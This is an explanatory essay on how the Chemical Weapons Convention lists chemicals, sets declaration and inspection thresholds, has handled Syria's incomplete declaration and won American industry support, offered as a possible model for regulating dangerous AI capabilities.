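# The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals as a model for restricting dangerous AI capabilities

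## How the Convention bans a purpose and lists chemicals for inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that bans chemical weapons but leaves most of the chemical industry free to make and sell its products. It has been in force since 29 April 1997. It has 193 member states, according to Rautenbach and Kumar's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a chapter on the treaty's trade rules. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements the treaty and sends inspectors to military sites and ordinary factories. The arrangement raises the general question of whether a law can restrict the dangerous part of an industry and leave the rest alone.

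Lawmakers now face that question about artificial intelligence (AI). A system that helps a chemist or a programmer with legitimate work may also help someone make a weapon or break into a hospital's computers. It would be convenient if governments could list the dangerous abilities, control those, and leave the rest of the industry alone. The Convention is an obvious model, but its ban depends on what a chemical is for. Its lists only determine which chemicals and plants a state must report on and open to inspection.

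### The general purpose criterion

Article II of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (the treaty's consolidated text) defines every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. The same rule covers every precursor, a chemical that can be used to make a toxic one. Diplomats call this rule, which contains no list of chemicals, the general purpose criterion.

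The Convention defines a toxic chemical very broadly, as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes, whatever its origin. This includes the chlorine used in waterworks and, in large enough doses, many medicines. Without the exception for purpose, Article II would outlaw much of what a pharmacy stocks, so whether a toxic chemical is banned depends almost entirely on what it is for.

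Article II permits the use of toxic chemicals for four kinds of purpose. The broadest covers industry, agriculture, research, medicine and other peaceful purposes. The second is protection against toxic chemicals, so a defence laboratory may keep a little nerve agent to test masks and detectors. Armed forces may also use toxic chemicals for military purposes that do not depend on poisoning anyone, such as fuelling rockets, and police may use them for law enforcement, including riot control. Because legality depends on purpose, police may fire tear gas at a riot, but an army that uses the same gas as a method of warfare breaks Article I.

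The condition about type and quantity matters because people can lie about their intentions. A director with forty tonnes of nerve agent cannot plausibly claim that it is for testing masks, and others can judge this without knowing what he intends.

The ban also covers munitions specifically designed to release toxic chemicals, and the equipment for using them, "together or separately", so a gas shell is a chemical weapon even when empty. A poison invented after the negotiations ended is also a chemical weapon from the first batch if its inventor intends it for use as a weapon, and no vote in The Hague is needed. The definition of a chemical weapons production facility likewise covers plants for the agents on the strictest list and plants for any other chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year. Under Article VII, each member state must carry the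 prohibitions into its criminal law, for people and companies on its territory and for its own nationals abroad.

In return for these restrictions, Article VI gives each state the right to develop, make, trade and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes. OPCW staff must avoid undue intrusion into that activity, and states must apply the article without hampering economic or technological development.

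### The three schedules and the guidelines for listing

Inspectors cannot see a purpose, though, and no organisation could check every toxic substance in the world economy, so the negotiators drew up three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that need closer watching. According to the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, which contains them, the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". They identify chemicals for verification, the treaty's term for reporting and inspection. A chemical can be a weapon without being listed, and when a dye works uses a listed chemical, it is normally just an ingredient.

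Schedule 1 has 16 entries, Schedule 2 has 14 and Schedule 3 has 17, with toxic chemicals in part A of each and precursors in part B. Every entry in Schedule 3 is a single named chemical, but many entries in Schedules 1 and 2 describe a whole family of related chemicals, so those two schedules cover more chemicals than they have entries. The OPCW's *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024), a guide for diplomats, explains that related chemicals may have similar effects, so a family entry includes dangerous chemicals that nobody has listed individually. The negotiators also exempted some members of some families, and one entry in Schedule 2 exempts two chemicals by name.

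Sarin, a nerve agent, is on Schedule 1. Under the guidelines in the OPCW annex, states deciding what belongs on that schedule must consider whether anyone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used the chemical as a weapon. They must also consider whether it poses a high risk for another reason, such as having a structure close to that of an agent already on the schedule, being sufficiently toxic, or serving as the precursor in the last step of making such an agent. Finally, they must consider whether it has "little or no use" for permitted purposes. Sarin easily fits these guidelines. The OPCW's guide for diplomats also lists the civilian products that industry makes with each of the four precursors on Schedule 1, and the entry for each is "Nothing".

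Thiodiglycol, on Schedule 2, is a precursor of sulphur mustard that manufacturers also use in water-based inks, dyes and plastics. The guidelines for this list cover toxic chemicals that pose a significant risk, and precursors that are important for making Schedule 1 agents or the toxic chemicals on Schedule 2 itself. The commercial criterion is that industry does not produce the chemical in large quantities for permitted purposes.

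Phosgene is on Schedule 3. Armies killed with it in the First World War, and industry now uses it to make foams, coatings, plastics and medicines. A chemical is a candidate for this list if states have produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon, if its toxicity poses some other risk, or if it is important for making certain chemicals on the other two lists. The commercial criterion is reversed for Schedule 3, where industry may produce the chemical in large quantities.

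The wording of the guidelines weakens from one schedule to the next. The risk is "high" in Schedule 1, "significant" in Schedule 2, and just "a risk" in Schedule 3. In the same order, a chemical's properties "would", "could", and "might" enable its use as a weapon. Legitimate production also grows from Schedule 1 to Schedule 3, and controls loosen with it. Rautenbach and Kumar attribute the lighter trade rules for Schedule 3 to the possibility of large commercial production.

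Phosgene shows most clearly how much commercial use affects where a chemical is listed. Its history alone would meet the first guideline for Schedule 1, but the Schedule 1 rules were built for chemicals with almost no market and could hardly be applied to a raw material of the plastics industry. UK government guidance (2016) for firms awaiting inspectors describes the schedules as roughly based on the degree of commercial use and the relevance to chemical warfare. That seems right, and it means that a chemical's deadliness does not by itself determine its schedule.

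The criteria leave room for judgment. States have to take them "into account", and the annex gives no tonnage for "large commercial quantities". The OPCW's wall chart, *Scheduled Chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, states that chemicals on Schedules 1 and 2 can have scientifically and economically important uses. Saxitoxin, an algal toxin on the top list, Schedule 1, is used in tiny amounts for diagnostic work, but the original rules required 30 days' notice before any shipment between states. A change that took effect in 1999 lets states give notice as late as the moment of transfer for medical or diagnostic shipments of 5 milligrams or less.

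### Thresholds for declaration and inspection

The treaty's Verification Annex sets out the duties that follow from a listing. The basic duty is the declaration, a state's yearly report to the OPCW on listed chemicals and the plants the Convention covers. The table gives the main rules from the OPCW text, including those for a fourth category, plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. Quantities are per year, but the Schedule 1 ceiling also limits what a state may hold at any one time.

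| Category | Permitted activity | Sites that a state must declare | Sites open to routine inspection | Transfers abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 (sarin) | Research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes only; at most 1 tonne per state, all Schedule 1 chemicals together | Every approved production facility; laboratories making less than 100 g for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes are exempt | Every declared facility | Member states only, for the same purposes; 30 days' notice; no onward transfer to a third state |
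| Schedule 2 (thiodiglycol) | Any permitted purpose; no ceiling | Sites that produce, process or consume more than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Sites above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes respectively | Member states only, since 29 April 2000 |
| Schedule 3 (phosgene) | Any permitted purpose; no ceiling | Sites that produce more than 30 tonnes of a listed chemical | Sites that produce more than 200 tonnes | Non-members too, if the recipient state certifies the end use |
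| Unlisted organic chemicals | Any permitted purpose; no ceiling | Sites that produce more than 200 tonnes in total, or have a plant that produces more than 30 tonnes of a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Sites above 200 tonnes on either measure | No specific limits |

Schedule 1 comes closest to a true prohibition. A state may make these chemicals at one small facility, whose vessels are limited in size. It may also approve one other site for protective work and others for research or medicine. Each of these additional sites may make at most 10 kilograms a year. The state must describe any new facility to the OPCW at least 180 days before work begins, and each year it must forecast every declared facility's production for the following year.

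Schedule 2 has no such ceiling. A firm may produce as much as it can sell to customers in member states, but above certain amounts its activity must be declared and is open to inspection. The one-kilogram threshold applies only to the incapacitating agent BZ. For thiodiglycol and the other precursors, the thresholds are one tonne for declaration and ten for inspection. The rules also cover buyers. A plastics firm that buys two tonnes of thiodiglycol a year and converts it into something else has to appear in its country's declaration. A firm that buys and uses up phosgene, a Schedule 3 chemical, does not, because only production of Schedule 3 chemicals counts towards a site declaration. This difference probably spares a very large number of customers from paperwork, but it also means that the OPCW knows much less about where Schedule 3 chemicals go once they leave the plant.

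Governments turn these thresholds into duties on companies. Under the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025), a site must make a declaration if its plants together expect to make more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical. A site whose three plants expect to make 20, 5 and 15 tonnes must therefore declare. A plant can disregard a mixture that contains less than 30 per cent of a Schedule 2 precursor, but for the toxic chemicals in part A of that schedule the cut-off is 1 per cent. A firm commits an offence if it receives the statutory notice and, without a reasonable excuse, fails to return its form on time.

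Inspections also become lighter further down the table. Schedule 1 facilities get systematic inspections and monitoring by on-site instruments. At Schedule 2 sites, inspectors must give at least 48 hours' notice, may stay up to 96 hours, and have a right to see records as appropriate. At Schedule 3 sites, they must give at least 120 hours' notice, visits are normally limited to 24 hours, and they can see records only if the state agrees that this would help. No site in Schedule 2 or below can receive more than two routine inspections a year.

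A further cap limits the combined number of inspections a state can receive each year at its Schedule 3 sites and its plants for unlisted chemicals. The limit is three plus 5 per cent of the sites the state has declared in both groups, or 20, whichever is lower. A state with 100 such sites can therefore receive at most eight inspections a year, and a state with 340 or more can receive at most 20.

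India's national authority, NACWC, states on its *Thresholds* page for Indian firms that inspection thresholds are generally ten times the declaration thresholds. The ratio is exactly ten for Schedule 2 but nearer seven for Schedule 3. For most unlisted organic chemicals, both thresholds are 200 tonnes.

### Plants that make unlisted chemicals

The fourth category exists because a factory can change what it makes. Such a site, called an "other chemical production facility" in the treaty, makes carbon compounds that are on none of the schedules. The NACWC notes some exclusions, among them pure hydrocarbons, explosives and metal carbonates, so a site that makes only those is not covered. The lower threshold for phosphorus, sulphur and fluorine makes sense because most of the nerve agents on the schedules are phosphorus compounds, and the schedules also include sulphur mustards.

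The UK guidance of 2016 gives the plants' versatile production capabilities as the reason for including them, and the chemicals themselves are not under suspicion. The particular aim of an inspection is to confirm that no Schedule 1 chemical is present. Inspectors choose sites at random, with weightings for geography and the character of each site. States delayed these inspections until three years after the treaty came into force, and a US rule in the Federal Register (1999) gives 29 April 2000 as the date the plants became subject to them. The reporting burden stayed light. A state reports each site's name, address, main activities and approximate number of relevant plants, and gives output in broad bands, but does not have to name the individual chemicals.

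A small workshop that makes an unlisted poison would fall below all of these thresholds, but the general purpose criterion would still apply to it. It could also face a challenge inspection, in which a member state that suspects a breach asks the OPCW to inspect a site in another member state. The site need not have been declared, and the caps on routine visits do not apply. The inspected state may learn the location only 12 hours before the team reaches its border.

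### AI models, weights and capabilities

It is harder to identify what a schedule would list for AI than for chemicals. An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than on rules written by a programmer. Developers set the weights through training, in which they run huge amounts of text or other data through the model and adjust the numbers until its outputs improve. Anyone who has the weights can copy the model and run it. Some developers publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access. A capability is a kind of task that tests show the model can do, such as translating a contract or finding a flaw in software. Developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training, and its useful and dangerous capabilities draw on the same weights.

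## What is declared and inspected in practice

A law can control the dangerous part of an industry and leave the rest alone only if the dangerous part is small enough to monitor. The Convention's reporting rules cover a few thousand plants worldwide. Each year inspectors visit about 4% of the plants they are allowed to inspect, and about two-thirds of those visits are to plants that make unlisted chemicals.

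### Declared plants and inspections worldwide

In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 5,502 plants that member states had to declare. Only 885 of them, or 16 per cent, were counted because of chemicals on the schedules. The other 4,617 made unlisted organic chemicals. Eighty of the 193 member states had at least one plant to declare. The table shows these counts beside the number of inspections. Its 2025 figures come from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), and its last two columns are calculated from the 2024 figures.

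| Category | Plants to declare | Plants open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Inspections in 2025 | Share visited in 2024 | Average gap between visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 11 | 39% | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 49 | 18% | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 10 | 2.7% | 37 years |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 130 | 3.1% | 32 years |
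| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 200 | 3.9% | 25 years |

These counts exclude plants that the reporting rules do not cover, such as those that make only pure hydrocarbons, and firms that buy phosgene without producing it. The controlled share of the whole chemical industry must therefore be smaller than the table might suggest.

Inspectors pay by far the closest attention to facilities that handle chemicals on the strictest list. These 28 facilities make up 0.5 per cent of declared plants but accounted for a tenth of the days that inspectors spent on industry in 2024. A visit to one took about 21 inspector-days, compared with about eight for a plant making unlisted chemicals. The other lists make less difference. A plant making a Schedule 3 chemical such as phosgene was slightly less likely to be visited than one making only unlisted chemicals, and half of the Schedule 2 plants handle too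 little to be subject to routine inspection.

OPCW inspectors made 241 industry visits in every year from 2015 to 2019. During the pandemic they made 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, and by 2024 the number had recovered only to 200. The budget that member states agreed in November 2025 provides for 241 again in 2027, which the UK government welcomed in its *Statement to the 30th session of the conference of states parties*. The plan for 2026 is 210, but in March 2026 the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff, warned that poor security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent inspectors from making even that many visits. The return to 241 is still only a plan, because delegates were due to consider changes to the 2027 programme and budget in November, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. If it happens, the average gap between visits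 will shrink from 25 years to 21.

### The United Kingdom in 2025

Britain's national authority deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). In 2025 one organisation filed a declaration on its past activities for Schedule 1, nine filed for Schedule 2 and none for Schedule 3, while 66 declared plants for unlisted chemicals. The largest group, 253 organisations, reported amounts of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals below the treaty's thresholds. Britain has no minimum quantity for these reports. The authority adds them up and sends the OPCW only a national total, so the OPCW does not receive the names of most British organisations that report.

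In 2025, eleven organisations received licences to handle chemicals on Schedule 1, the strictest list, for medical, pharmaceutical or research purposes. Two of them could also produce the chemicals. Licence holders must report their production and use each year. One shipment of a Schedule 1 chemical entered the country, after the government gave the OPCW the required notice.

The number of British plants in the system has fallen considerably since 1998, when 14 organisations declared Schedule 3 production and 153 declared plants for unlisted chemicals. The department does not explain the fall. Firms may have closed, moved abroad or dropped below the thresholds, and the counts are not enough to tell whether the Convention contributed.

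OPCW teams carried out five routine inspections in Britain in 2025. Three were at plants that make unlisted chemicals. The other two were at Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory, where one team inspected the country's Schedule 1 facility and another inspected the site that stores and destroys old chemical weapons. Inspectors visited no Schedule 2 sites that year, compared with three such visits in 2024.

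### Thiodiglycol in an ink factory

Suppose a British ink maker uses 12 tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, the ink ingredient and mustard gas precursor on Schedule 2. In the autumn the firm tells the national authority how much it expects to use the following year, and the authority must send that forecast to the OPCW at least 60 days before the year begins. The government must then report what the firm actually used within 90 days of the year's end. The firm needs no licence under the Chemical Weapons Act to buy thiodiglycol or to double its output of ink, because those licences are only for Schedule 1 chemicals.

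The factory uses more than ten tonnes, so it is open to inspection. The UK government's guide for firms, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes the visit. The OPCW gives at least 48 hours' notice, and the national authority telephones the company as soon as that notice arrives. Two to four inspectors usually come, with an escort of two officials and a technical adviser from Porton Down. Firms do not declare their manufacturing processes, so the inspectors know little about the factory in advance, and the company begins with a briefing of up to three hours.

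The inspectors then walk round the site. They usually ask to see the production lines, control rooms, disused plants, waste treatment, laboratories, warehouses and first-aid room. The guide gives no reason for including the first-aid room, but presumably a stock of antidotes that an ink maker would not need would be a warning sign.

After the tour, the team works out a mass balance, which compares the amount of a chemical that came into the site with the amounts that the firm used, sold, threw away or still has. If the ink maker started the year with none in stock, bought 12 tonnes, put 11 into ink and has half a tonne left, it must account for the missing half tonne with records of waste, spillage or resale. The inspectors check the balance against invoices, delivery notes, stocktakes and effluent records. They go back three calendar years at Schedule 2 sites, and one year at Schedule 3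 sites and plants for unlisted chemicals. They also look for any sign of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals.

The company can protect its trade secrets during an inspection. It may cover unrelated equipment, log off computers, or let the inspectors pick a few files at random from a cabinet instead of reading them all. The guide warns companies to use these measures sparingly, because routinely hiding things looks suspicious. Within 24 hours of finishing the inspection, the team drafts a report, and the company can ask for changes if it contains errors or sensitive business information. British officials then check that the inspectors have erased their computer drives and are not taking documents away without the company's consent.

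Occasionally the team also tests samples. Plant staff take them while the inspectors watch, and two extra inspectors usually come to do the analysis, on site if there is a suitable laboratory. Sampling depends less on the company's own paperwork than any other part of an inspection. Only six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024 included it. From 2015 to 2024, 55 of 1,923 inspections did, or about 3 per cent, with none in 2021 or 2022.

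The cost to firms is harder to establish. The British annual report counts declarations, licences and inspections but does not give their cost, so the official figures can't be compared directly with the value of the industry's sales. The work required gives some idea of the expense. According to the guide, a typical British Schedule 2 site is inspected for up to 96 hours every three or four years, plus up to a day for the report. It must also keep its records in order and have knowledgeable staff on hand. A plant for unlisted chemicals fills in a short yearly form and, at the 2024 rate, is inspected for a day or two about once every 30 years. This must be a very small expense for a large manufacturer, but it could weigh more on a small firm where the same person runs the plant and fills in the forms.

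Trade in the listed chemicals continues on a large scale despite the treaty's controls. For 2023, states declared transfers of about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals and 9,300 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals. These totals do not show how much larger the trade would have been without the treaty.

### Exports and mismatched records

Suppose the ink maker sells five tonnes of its thiodiglycol to a customer in another member state. Britain declares the export, the other country declares the import, and the OPCW compares the two figures. In principle this is a good check, because a seller who diverted part of the shipment could hide it only if the buyer's government also recorded a false amount.

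The figures declared by exporting and importing states usually disagree. Of the 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between member states in 2023, 807 were above the threshold for declaration. The OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of those, or 70 per cent, involving 89 states. Many of the causes could be innocent. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January falls into different years in the two countries' declarations, and two governments may treat a mixture differently. But the OPCW publishes only the number of discrepancies, not the tonnage, so an outsider cannot tell whether they are mostly rounding errors or whole missing shipments. With so many discrepancies, a real diversion would also be hard to pick out.

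The same comparison works well for Schedule 1. States declared 29 transfers of those chemicals for 2023, and for 28 of them both the sender and the recipient had notified the OPCW and declared the transfer. Both governments must give notice before each shipment, and there are few enough shipments for officials to follow each one. This would be much harder with hundreds of thousands of tonnes of industrial chemicals.

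Some data also arrive late. For activities in 2024, 76 states met the deadline and another 25 filed during the following year, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Kuwait filed on 30 March 2026, almost a year late. For activities in 2025, 72 states filed on time.

### Confidence and deterrence

According to the British guide, routine inspection builds confidence that each state is keeping its obligations and should deter anyone thinking of breaking them. Both reasons seem reasonable. To divert thiodiglycol, a company would have to falsify its purchase, stock and waste records so that they still balanced, and rely on its staff to keep quiet when inspectors questioned them. Governments can also see that their rivals' factories undergo the same inspections as their own.

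Inspectors found mistakes in many declarations, and in 108 of the 200 inspections in 2024 they recommended that the state provide further information. The guide describes such corrections as mostly minor, such as a wrong address or the wrong number of plants. Eleven inspections raised an issue that required further attention, a category for more serious errors such as a plant that the firm should have declared but didn't. Because of errors in the declarations, three teams arrived at sites that were not subject to inspection. No team recorded an "uncertainty", the most serious finding, which inspectors use when missing records or blocked access prevent them from confirming that a site is clean.

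The absence of uncertainties does not prove that nobody is diverting chemicals, because the result would be the same if a few firms were diverting them and hiding it well, particularly when so few teams take samples. Measuring deterrence would require knowing how many people considered cheating and decided against it, which declarations don't record.

If the OPCW inspected plants that make unlisted chemicals at random, at the 2024 rate, each plant would have about a 27 per cent chance of at least one visit in ten years. The real selection is weighted, so the odds differ from site to site. The prospect of a visit would probably worry a commercial firm, which could lose its reputation and its licence. A government that owns the factory, writes the declaration and can prepare the staff has much less to fear, and it could also do prohibited work in a building it never declares.

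### Challenge inspections and Syria's declaration

Challenge inspections were supposed to deal with undeclared buildings, but according to the British guide, no state has yet initiated or received one. The OPCW recorded no requests in 2024, and the Director-General mentioned none when he reviewed the open cases in March 2026.

No country has ever requested a challenge inspection, though there have been suspicions of violations. The Director-General described allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war as a serious concern, but he said that the OPCW's staff had no authority to act on their own initiative and had received no sufficiently substantiated request. The countries concerned were instead holding a dialogue under Article IX, a much milder step than the challenge inspections at 12 hours' notice that the same article allows. A government that demands an inspection makes a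 public accusation and risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, which may be why Britain and others have held only practice exercises. The threat of an inspection might still deter violations, but after nearly three decades without one, it is hard to know how seriously states take it.

Syria shows what can happen when a government leaves things out of its declaration. It joined the Convention in 2013, and from 2014 the OPCW's experts raised 26 issues about gaps and inconsistencies in what it had declared. Syria amended the declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research and development facilities, work on six further chemical warfare agents and a substantial quantity of munitions. By the end of 2024, seven of the issues had been resolved. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions.

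The OPCW soon recognised that Syria's declaration was incomplete, and its staff reported this year after year. Sampling helped them identify the gaps. In November 2018 inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at a government research centre in Barzah, and six years later Syria had still not given them the technical information needed to resolve the issue. The OPCW had no way to make an unwilling government open its files and sites. Member states took away some of Syria's rights in the organisation in 2021, but the declaration remained incomplete.

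Access improved only after President Assad fled in December 2024. Syria had declared 26 sites, but information given to the OPCW suggested that more than 100 others may have been involved in chemical weapons activities, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. By March 2026 OPCW teams had visited 20 locations since the change of government and received tens of thousands of pages of documents. Even with a cooperative government, inspectors could not always examine what they came to see. In January 2026 a team went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might have counted as chemical weapons. Syrian officials said the cylinders had been moved to a scrapyard a month earlier and had reportedly been destroyed there.

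In May 2026 the searches found a large quantity of undeclared chemical weapons, the OPCW's new Director-General said in remarks reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). On 15 June Syria added more facilities, materials, munitions and storage sites to its declaration, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR). At the end of June, 19 of the 26 issues were still open. The OPCW's Executive Council nevertheless voted on 9 July to restore Syria's rights, adopting a proposal that Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described as the product of broad consensus in *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026). In August inspectors confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. In early November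 another team found what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

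## How the American chemical industry came to support the treaty

Inspectors depend on companies to let them in and keep honest records, so it helps if the companies want the treaty to work. The largest American chemical companies did. The industry had lobbied against a much weaker agreement thirty years earlier, but in April 1997 executives of 40 chemical companies, including Dow, DuPont and Monsanto, asked the Senate to approve the Convention, even though it would open some of their own plants to foreign inspectors. Their letter is in the record of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing of 15 April 1997.

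### From military contracts to the Geneva talks

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of chemical weapons in war but lets states make and store them. In the 1960s American chemical companies lobbied against it and pressed the government to spend more on chemical warfare.

The Vietnam War then damaged the industry's reputation. In 1966 and 1967 students held hundreds of demonstrations against recruiters from Dow, which made napalm. Veterans later sued the makers of Agent Orange, a dioxin-contaminated herbicide that American forces had sprayed over Vietnam. Monsanto's share of the settlement was about $83 million. In the 1970s residents of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, found chemicals seeping up through their lawns. A subsidiary of Occidental Petroleum had buried the waste decades earlier. In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed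 thousands of people.

Over the same period, companies became reluctant to help make chemical weapons. The US Army wanted a new kind of nerve-gas weapon, the binary weapon, which keeps two less toxic ingredients apart until it is fired. In 1990 Occidental's chemical company refused to sell the army one of the materials it needed, and the government backed down from forcing the sale.

By then the industry was helping diplomats in Geneva write a ban. President Reagan had proposed the treaty in 1984, and President Bush signed it in 1993. By the time of the Senate hearing, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), the main trade body, had worked on the project for close to 20 years, according to its president, Frederick Webber. He told the senators that his members had at first shared many of the treaty critics' worries. Their top priority in the talks was to protect trade secrets.

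### What the companies obtained

The CMA tested the treaty before endorsing it. It ran seven full trial inspections at chemical plants and tried out the reporting forms, according to *Industry, business support CWC* (White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997). The working group concluded that the safeguards against spying and unreasonable searches were strong. The CMA's president said the trials had revealed no extensive burden on industry, according to *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention* (Remillard, 1997). The working group and the CMA's president were both campaigning for ratification, and neither described what the trial inspectors had managed to find out when announcing these conclusions.

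Mock inspections by the US government were less reassuring. Kathleen Bailey, an arms control specialist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory who opposed the treaty, told the Senate hearing about some in which chemists had analysed soil and water from outside the buildings of two industrial plants. At one plant, they could detect a batch of a chemical at least three weeks after production had ended. At the other, they could identify the product and some details of how the company made it. The negotiators knew of this danger, so they limited the compounds that inspectors could look for and required samples to stay on site unless analysis there did not settle a question.

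Companies also got a say in what inspectors would see. During a challenge inspection, the host government negotiates with the inspectors over which places, records and data they may examine, an arrangement called managed access. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official who would oversee inspections of American companies, promised to give inspectors only what was relevant to the suspected breach, by the least intrusive means. The government could also reject individual inspectors before they came to the country.

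For routine visits, Reinsch planned to agree on ground rules with each company in advance. Biden asked him how this would help Dixie Chemical, a Texas firm with about 200 employees that was worried about its manufacturing secrets. Reinsch answered that his officials would ask Dixie which parts of the plant and procedures it wanted to keep private, then draft an agreement that kept inspectors away from them. This was possible because the inspectors only needed to establish that Dixie was not making a Schedule 1 chemical, which they could often do without learning the temperature and pressure of its reactors.

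The tonnage thresholds spared small producers, and Biden, the senior Democrat on the committee, credited the industry with helping to obtain them. Whole branches of manufacturing were also exempt, so breweries and companies that make only plastics have nothing to declare, even though both produce organic chemicals in bulk. Company representatives had also helped to design the form for plants that make unlisted chemicals. The form was three pages long, mostly addresses and boxes to tick, and companies did not have to report what the plant made.

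The last benefit came from the treaty's limits on trade with states outside it. American negotiators under Reagan and Bush had insisted on these limits to put pressure on other countries. If the Senate rejected the treaty, the limits would apply to American companies instead, and competitors in member states could take their customers.

### The Senate debate of 1997

Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the committee, called the hearing to show what the treaty would do to business. He said it would affect at least 3,000 companies and perhaps 8,000, while the CMA represented only 191. Steve Forbes, the magazine publisher, repeated the figure of 8,000 and listed the industries he thought were at risk, including brewers, cosmetics firms and makers of ballpoint pen ink. He argued that small companies would suffer most. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, had told the committee a week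 earlier that big companies cope well with regulation and even benefit from it, because it keeps smaller rivals out.

The opponents' cost estimates varied widely. Kevin Kearns, who represented about 1,000 mostly family-owned firms, expected an inspection to cost between $10,000 and $500,000. Sterling Chemicals wrote that it would need at least $200,000 to $300,000 to prepare for one and see it through, even though its name was also on the CMA's letter in favour of the treaty. Ultramar Diamond Shamrock, an oil company, put the cost of reporting at up to $500,000 a year for its three refineries.

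Ultramar had misread the treaty. Its letter listed seven chemicals it thought it would have to report, including chlorine, ammonia and sulphuric acid, but none of the seven is scheduled or organic. Wayne Spears, who made plastic pipe fittings in California, told the senators that he would not go ahead with an expansion employing another 200 to 300 people while he was unsure what the treaty required. As a buyer of resins and solvents he would probably have had nothing to declare, but nobody had convinced him of that.

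Ralph Johnson, Dixie's vice president for environmental affairs, made a better case. He accepted that the paperwork was manageable and said that his firm made no listed chemicals. He objected that it would still have to declare itself as a maker of unlisted ones, which would expose it to inspection. A large company making a common plastic can buy its process from an engineering firm, so an inspector who sees the equipment learns little of value. Dixie made small batches of specialty chemicals using methods it had developed itself, which no rival could buy. An inspector watching one reactor could learn the ingredients, the catalyst and the reaction time.

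Bailey and Forbes also raised a constitutional problem. If a company refused a challenge inspection, the government would need a criminal warrant, which requires evidence of probable cause, but the country requesting the inspection does not have to supply that evidence. The administration replied that it would always obtain a warrant when a company refused, but it did not explain where the evidence would come from.

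The treaty's supporters answered with much lower numbers. Reinsch expected about 2,000 plant sites to file declarations, more than 90 per cent of them using only the short form. Biden counted 11 facilities for Schedule 1, fewer than 35 for Schedule 2, about 100 for Schedule 3 and up to 1,800 companies that made unlisted chemicals. Support went beyond the largest firms. The White House working group listed a second trade association, which represented makers of synthetic organic chemicals. It had more than 260 members, typically small businesses. Webber added that a third of his members had sales below $100 million.

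On 24 April the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before it came into force.

### Whose forecasts were right

Later records favour the supporters on the number of companies affected. The OPCW counted 5,502 declared plants worldwide in 2024. Helms's upper figure of 8,000 burdened companies would have required far more declared sites than that in the United States alone in 1997, which is very hard to believe. The comparison is not exact, because one firm may own several plants. The number of British plants in the system also fell by more than half after 1998, so American numbers may have fallen too. Helms's lower figure of 3,000 is harder to rule out.

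Forbes's list was mostly wrong because it included exempt industries and companies that only buy unlisted chemicals. But he was right about some ink makers, because those that use enough thiodiglycol have to declare it.

The supporters were less reliable on inspections. Webber told the Senate that only some 200 facilities would have to both report and accept inspections, and the White House working group expected about 140 companies to be subject to routine visits. These figures held only for the first three years, after which plants making unlisted chemicals could be inspected too. Johnson had been right that Dixie would be open to inspection. But the treaty capped visits at 20 a year, and Biden expected roughly 1,900 American sites to declare Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals, so each site's chance of a visit would be about 1 per cent a year.

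Nobody can settle the argument about espionage in the same way. Bailey claimed that an inspector could steal secrets with almost no risk of detection, and if she was right, the absence of detected thefts would prove very little. Sampling, the method that worried her most, has been rare, which gives firms like Dixie some protection. The question of warrants is also unsettled, because no state has ever requested a challenge inspection.

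### Why the companies supported it

The CMA's case in 1997 relied heavily on exports. According to Remillard, its president warned that American companies could lose as much as $600 million a year in foreign sales if the Senate refused to ratify. The White House working group put the figure at $500 million to $600 million and described it as covering both imports and exports. Even if all $600 million was exports, it was only about 1 per cent of the industry's $60 billion in annual exports. A possible loss of that size would certainly lead a trade body to lobby, but it cannot explain why the industry had begun to help with the treaty long before any American company faced trade limits under it.

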